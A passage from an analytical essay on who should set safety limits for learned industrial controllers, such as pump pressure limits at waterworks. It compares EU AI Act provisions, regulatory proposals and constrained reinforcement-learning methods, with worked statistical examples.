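| Average time between burst mains, if the relief valve fails 1 time in 200 and a main then bursts | 5,500 years | 13 months |

An operator who tolerates one such accident in 5,000 years, like the owner of the distillation tower in the earlier example, can reasonably accept this controller. All 5,000 operators can accept it for the same reason, yet a main would still burst somewhere nearly every year. Article 9 mentions "overall" remaining risk, but this seems to mean the combined risk from all of a system's hazards. Nothing in the article clearly requires the developer to multiply that risk by the number of controllers it sells.

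Assuming independence is also optimistic, because all 5,000 plants run the same policy. If a heatwave pushed demand above the range in the training data, many could fail together. In the extreme case, every plant would exceed its limit on the same day, about once every 27 years. Each plant's probability would still match the declared 1 in 10,000 per day, but repair crews would face 5,000 problems at once.

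Suppose the declaration is wrong and the true rate is 1 in 1,000 days, ten times the declared rate. A single operator would probably not notice, since it would still have a 69 percent chance (0.999^365) of a year without violations. Even after one violation, the operator couldn't easily tell a false declaration from bad luck.

The developer could notice the discrepancy within a week, because across 5,000 plants it would expect 3 or 4 violations at the declared rate and 35 at the true one. The Act requires it to collect and analyze data on how its systems perform after sale. But the developer writes the monitoring plan, so it largely decides whether operators report every violation or only those that cause trouble. The original Act would have let the Commission impose a common template for these plans. The European Parliament and Council removed that power, and the Commission must instead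 publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. This gives developers more flexibility and makes them less likely to all count violations the same way.

Authorities would notice much later. Developers must report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious injuries, serious damage to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A few minutes of high pressure that the relief valve handles doesn't qualify. If the plants were spread evenly across the EU's 27 countries, each national authority would see a burst main about once in 30 years at the declared rate and once in 3 years at the true one. National authorities pass their incident reports to the Commission, which could see about nine burst mains a year instead of the expected one. By then the developer would have records of hundreds of violations, if it had asked the operators to send them.

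## Proposals for who should set the limits

The EU AI Act leaves the threshold to the developer, at least at first. Lawyers, equipment makers and researchers have proposed other arrangements. It helps to compare them by whether whoever sets the threshold knows the plant, has a reason to be strict and answers to the people at risk, and whether anyone else can check the result.

| Proposal | Who picks the number | Knows the plant | Reason to be strict | Answers to those at risk | Others can check |
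|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management-based rules | The firm, under supervision | Good | Weak | Fair | Fair |
| A bright line for AI | Nobody, since the line separates types of AI | Fair | Weak | Fair | Good |
| Licensed private regulators | A private regulator, to meet the government's targets | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair |
| A limit stated by the user | Usually the operator | Good | Weak | Weak | Good |
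| One policy for many limits | The operator | Good | Weak | Weak | Fair |
| A limit inferred from judgments | People who label examples | Good | Depends on the labelers | Depends on the labelers | Poor |

These are rough judgments, and nobody has tested the proposals against each other.

### Management-based rules for a varied technology

Coglianese and Crum argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) that AI varies too much and changes too fast for fixed rules. AI systems recommend films, detect skin cancer and drive cars, and they differ in their network designs and in how they can cause harm. A regulator that prescribed either the design or the result would have to know the right answer for each use. Coglianese and Crum would instead use management-based rules, under which each firm documents what its AI is for, keeps revising its safeguards and undergoes outside audits. They cite studies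 in which toxic air pollution and foodborne illness fell after lawmakers introduced similar planning rules.

Pump controllers for waterworks may also differ in their networks, training data and simulators. That is a good reason not to prescribe a design, but a pressure limit of 8 bar works equally well for all of them, and they could all damage the same pipes. Coglianese and Crum concede in a footnote that AI with a narrow task, or inside a larger machine, can reasonably be held to the usual performance test, as AI-assisted brakes can be held to the test for any brakes. Most industrial controllers fit that description, so variety is a much weaker argument against a common limit for them than for chatbots.

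Sites differ in the limits they need. Old pipes burst at lower pressures than new ones, and in the uniform-limit experiment a limit that suited one task severely impaired performance on others. These differences support management-based rules for all waterworks, whether or not they use AI, since plants with conventional controllers have old pipes too. Online learning is the exception, because it makes the controllers themselves diverge over time.

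A firm can comply with such rules without serious effort. Coglianese and Crum expect this and propose audits, plus closer supervision of tools that have already caused problems or could do more harm. In the strictest version, the regulator approves the firm's plan. An auditor can easily check that a plan exists, but judging whether its pressure limit of 8 bar should have been 7 takes nearly as much knowledge as setting the limit.

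The proposal also relies on people staying alert, and one of its own examples suggests that this is difficult. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but had not correctly classified her, and the human monitor was allegedly watching television. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked for more testing at night. When a controller acts every minute or faster, people have to oversee it mostly by setting limits beforehand and reading the records afterwards.

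### A bright line drawn with the suppliers

In *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, a briefing published in April 2025, makers of industrial control systems propose a line that regulators could adopt. Tim Roxey, a former security chief at NERC, led the research with a working group of suppliers that included ABB, Honeywell, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric. People from NERC and Idaho National Laboratory also took part. The International Society of Automation, which helped set up the group, states that the briefing isn't its official position.

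The criteria depend on how critical the controlled equipment is and on the type of AI:

| Equipment | Generative AI, such as a chatbot | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Most critical, such as a reactor's safety-related systems | May advise, but a person makes every decision | May act alone |
| Moderately critical | May propose specific actions, but a person decides | May act alone |
| Least critical | May take limited actions alone | May act alone |

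A learned controller belongs in the right-hand column, so it could run anything, including safety equipment. But the Japanese guidelines for chemical plants exclude machine learning from any safety function that requires safety integrity level (SIL) 2 or higher.

The briefing justifies the difference by calling machine learning deterministic, which normally means that the same input always produces the same output. A frozen policy can meet that definition and still do something dangerous in a situation nobody tested. A policy that learns online soon stops meeting it, and the briefing mentions that machine learning adjusts with use. Under a limit that applies on average, the best policy may have to choose at random, so it wouldn't meet the definition either.

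One of the briefing's fictional examples also weakens the case for the dividing line. An operator follows an AI assistant's advice and sets a car-charging station's maximum load from a machine learning forecast. The forecast is wrong, the power line overloads, and the area loses electricity. The error came from the ordinary machine learning, and the human who was supposed to catch it approved the number. The briefing proposes an automatic check against live grid measurements.

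The suppliers have an interest in criteria that allow their machine learning products everywhere. The resulting regulations would typically bind the operators, not the suppliers. In their favor, the suppliers did rule out some uses of a product that many customers want, and they argue that companies hesitate to invest while the rules are unclear. An inspector could also check compliance quickly by finding out whether a person approves each action.

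But the criteria contain no numerical limits, so somebody would still have to choose the pressure limit. The briefing describes an older practice that is more useful for this. When engineers couldn't fully verify a complicated digital device, they put it inside a simple protective device that they could test completely. A regulator or operator can set a numerical limit for that outer device.

### Licensed private regulators

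In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose dividing the job of setting limits between government and private regulators. The government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses several private regulators. Each AI company must hire one. The private regulators write the detailed rules, collect data from their clients and penalize violations. They compete on cost and convenience, but a regulator whose clients miss the government's target can lose its license.

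For the waterworks, the government might decide how many burst mains are acceptable, and a private regulator would work out that this requires a pressure limit of 8 bar. Hadfield and Clark want this division because governments lack technical skill, while the industry committees that write standards lack democratic authority. They see no need for democratic oversight when a hazard is purely technical, as when a private institute developed safety standards for steamboat boilers that were exploding in the 1830s.

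The scheme may still be needed for the many controller limits that resemble limits on boilers. People who agree that boilers shouldn't explode can still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it, and someone has to decide that before an engineer can set the pressure limit.

A private regulator that depends on its clients for income may go easy on them, as some of New Zealand's building certifiers seem to have done. Hadfield and Clark raise this problem and cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They also cite weak government oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They reply that a government can watch five or ten regulators more closely than a thousand companies, and that rival regulators have a reason to report cheating.

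Pooling the plants also helps the government detect lax rules, but only if they raise the burst rate a lot. Suppose each of five regulators supervises 1,000 waterworks, and the government tolerates one burst main per plant every 5,000 years. That allows 0.2 bursts a year across each regulator's plants. If one regulator's lax rules made bursts ten times as common, its plants would have about four in two years instead of 0.4, and the government would notice. If lax rules only doubled the rate, its plants would have about four in ten years instead of two, which could easily be chance.

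The scheme also needs enough customers to support several regulators. Hadfield and Clark doubt that it would work where only two or three companies build a given kind of AI, as may well be the case with controllers for a particular type of distillation tower. Hadfield advised OpenAI and Clark is a founder of Anthropic, both companies that such a scheme could cover.

### A limit the user types in

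Some researchers would rather give the choice to the user and make the developer responsible for honoring it. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), designed a family of algorithms for this. The user supplies a measure of unwanted behavior, g, which is above zero when there is too much of it, and a tolerated probability, δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

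$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where D is the available data and a(D) is the policy that the algorithm produces from it. It works in four steps:

1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses one part to find a candidate policy that should perform well and pass the coming test.
3. It uses the other part to calculate how bad the unwanted behavior could plausibly be, given the amount of data.
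4. If even that figure is acceptable, it releases the policy. Otherwise it reports "no solution found".

Suppose a water company accepts pressure above 8 bar on at most 5 percent of days and sets δ at 5 percent. Under a candidate policy, pressure exceeds 8 bar on 2 percent of n simulated test days. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool, adds a margin of √(ln 20 / 2n) to that rate. With 1,000 test days, the upper bound is 5.9 percent, so the algorithm does not release the policy. With 2,000 days, the bound falls to 4.7 percent and the policy passes.

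Thomas and colleagues tried a reinforcement learning version on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy calculated how much insulin to inject before a meal, and the unwanted behavior was causing low blood sugar more often than the existing treatment did. In 200 trials the algorithm never chose a policy that made low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often did, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm could improve the treatment with one to five months of data. The researchers present this as a proof of principle and don't recommend either algorithm for patients.

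A tolerated probability, δ, of 5 percent means that the algorithm may release an unacceptable policy from up to 5 percent of the data sets it could have received. Such a policy would stay unacceptable every day until somebody replaced it, so δ is not the share of days on which things go wrong. In the diabetes version, the limit came from the existing treatment, so a poor treatment would have led to a lenient limit.

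The developer keeps some influence through the choice of statistical test, which matters enormously for rare events. Suppose the user tolerates a violation on 1 day in 10,000, again with δ at 5 percent, and the candidate policy has no violations at all during testing:

| Test | Clean days needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Student's t-test | 2 |
| Exact calculation (the rule of three) | About 30,000 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | About 150 million |

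The t-test estimates uncertainty from the variation in the data, so after two days without a violation its estimate is zero. It is a reasonable approximation for common events but useless here. Hoeffding's inequality is valid but doesn't take into account that violations are rare. Thomas and colleagues name both as standard tools, so an operator who sets a limit should also ask which test the developer chose.

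In an article from UMass Amherst, Thomas argues that users should define unwanted behavior themselves, because one paper had listed 21 definitions of fairness alone. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't prevent behavior the user never considered. At a plant, the user is normally the operator, who saves money if the limit is loose. But nothing in the mathematics requires the operator to set the limit. A regulator could set g and δ and leave everything else to the operator. If the algorithm then returned "no solution found", the regulator would know that the evidence wasn't good enough.

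### One policy for many limits

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe a kind of policy that takes the limit as an input, which lets operators see what each limit costs before they choose one. For the chiller, the operator would see a curve running from 6 dollars an hour at an average of 1 degree to 10 dollars an hour at 4 degrees, and could pick any point on it without retraining the policy.

The policy has to train with different limits. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019) draws a limit uniformly at random for each training episode, so that the controller explores both cautious and high-reward behavior. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect data at only a few limits. To estimate the rest, they split an action's predicted reward and cost into one part that depends on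 the situation and another that depends on the limit. They then calculate the best balance of reward and cost for each limit and train one policy to reproduce it.

A developer who has only old operating records faces a harder problem. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyze policies that learn from such records to produce whatever reward and cost the user requests, in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The possible gap between request and result grows with 1/α + 2, where at least a share α of the records has the requested combination of reward and cost. If α drops from 10 percent to 1 percent, this factor rises from 12 to 102. An operator who requests a high reward and a very low cost may get neither, because the records contain so few examples of that combination. Adding a cost penalty and giving more weight to good examples improved results in the paper's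 tests.

In another comparison, *GAS* (2026) found that an earlier method of this kind exceeded tight limits and was needlessly cautious with loose ones. Operators who chose the strictest setting, and so had the most reason to care about the limit, would have been the most likely to see the controller exceed it. Each setting, or at least each strict one, therefore needs its own test.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) objects to choosing a point on the curve when the harm is serious. It argues that a limit above zero contains an arbitrary notion of acceptable risk and confuses the safety requirement with a setting that developers adjust to make training work. This is a fair criticism of research benchmarks, where researchers usually raise the limit for harder tasks, as Li and colleagues do. *SB-TRPO* proposes allowing no unsafe states instead, but somebody still has to define "unsafe". For example, a controller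 could be required never to exceed 8 bar or never to exceed 9 bar. Both rules allow zero violations, but the pipes may burst under the higher limit.

Even after the operator picks a total, the software may have to turn it into a limit for each step. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes basing each step's limit on how much of the total is left, how much time is left, and the circumstances.

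Converting a daily average into hourly limits can concentrate the heat in one part of the day. An average of 2 degrees gives the chiller 48 degree-hours a day. Suppose the software sets each hour's limit by dividing the remaining degree-hours by the remaining hours. The first hour's limit is 2 degrees, which rules out the gentle setting (4 degrees) and permits the harder one (1 degree). After 16 hours at 1 degree, 32 degree-hours remain for 8 hours, so the limit reaches 4 and the controller switches to the gentle setting until midnight. The saving is the same 7.33 dollars an hour as before, but the people in the building in the evening get all the 4-degree hours. The operator chose only the average, and this timing results from the developer's formula.

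### A number nobody stated

BCOOLER's facility managers could recognize a bad situation much more easily than they could write limits in advance. This is the best argument for inferring the limit from people's judgments. In the method that Li and colleagues published in 2026, a person compares pairs of runs and also labels each run safe or unsafe. A model then assigns each run a cost C so that the probability of preferring run 1 to run 2 is

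$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C_2-C_1)}}$$

If run 2's cost is 2 higher than run 1's, the probability is 88 percent. The model treats a "safe" label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit, whose cost it sets to zero on the learned scale.

Comparisons show the order of the runs but little about the distances between them. Suppose the true limit is an average cost of 25, and four runs have true costs of 10, 18, 22 and 90. A model that learned costs of 10, 18, 22 and 30 would rank and label every run correctly. But it would put the average at 20, within the limit, when the true average is 35. Li and colleagues correct for this by pushing the learned cost of unsafe runs further above zero, by a distance they call the dead zone. A dead zone of 1 worked well in their tests, while 2 made the controller too cautious. During training, the method adjusts the distance until the model predicts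 as many unsafe runs as the labelers report.

The dead zone is another margin in the developer's software, and it is harder to explain to an operator than BCOOLER's margin. The method also assumes that labelers never make mistakes or disagree, and it used 20,000 queries per task, which would take a person about 56 hours at ten seconds each.

If a controller whose limit was learned from labelers' judgments bursts a water main, responsibility is hard to assign. The labelers only judged individual runs and may never have seen one like the accident. The developer chose which runs to show them and how to fit the model, but didn't choose the limit. The operator accepted a controller whose limit it couldn't read. Under the EU AI Act, the developer would probably have to answer for the accident first, because the Act requires the developer to define thresholds before testing.

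A sensible remedy is to turn the learned limit back into a stated one. The developer can run the finished model on many situations, find the pressures at which its output changes from safe to unsafe, and give the operator those figures to approve or correct. The developer thus uses the labelers' judgments to draft the limit, and a named person adopts it. This would also let residents or tenants do some of the labeling, which none of the other proposals does. Their inconsistent answers would at least show where people disagree.

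### Recording who chose what

Any of these arrangements works better if somebody records who made each decision. AI developers already publish model cards, which list basic facts such as the type of model and its training data. Coglianese and Crum note that the cards are voluntary, that some experts doubt they contain enough information, and that lawmakers would have to decide whether the public or only regulators should see them.

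Gilbert and colleagues proposed a version for systems that keep changing, in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A reward report records what a system optimizes for and the assumptions behind its design, and the developer updates it as the system changes. Extended to limits, an entry for the waterworks might look like this:

| Decision | Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Pressure at the pump outlet | Developer |
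| Form | Highest value in each minute | Operator |
| Number | 8 bar | Operator, from the age of the pipes |
| Safety margin | 1 standard deviation of the predictions | Developer |
| Tolerated violations | 1 day in 10,000 | Developer |
| Evidence | 100,000 simulated days | Developer |

A record like this doesn't force anyone to set stricter limits, and a firm can fill it in carelessly. It is useful only if its entries are dated and inspectors can read them. If a software update halves the safety margin while the limit stays at 8 bar, an inspector who can read both versions will see who loosened the rule and when.
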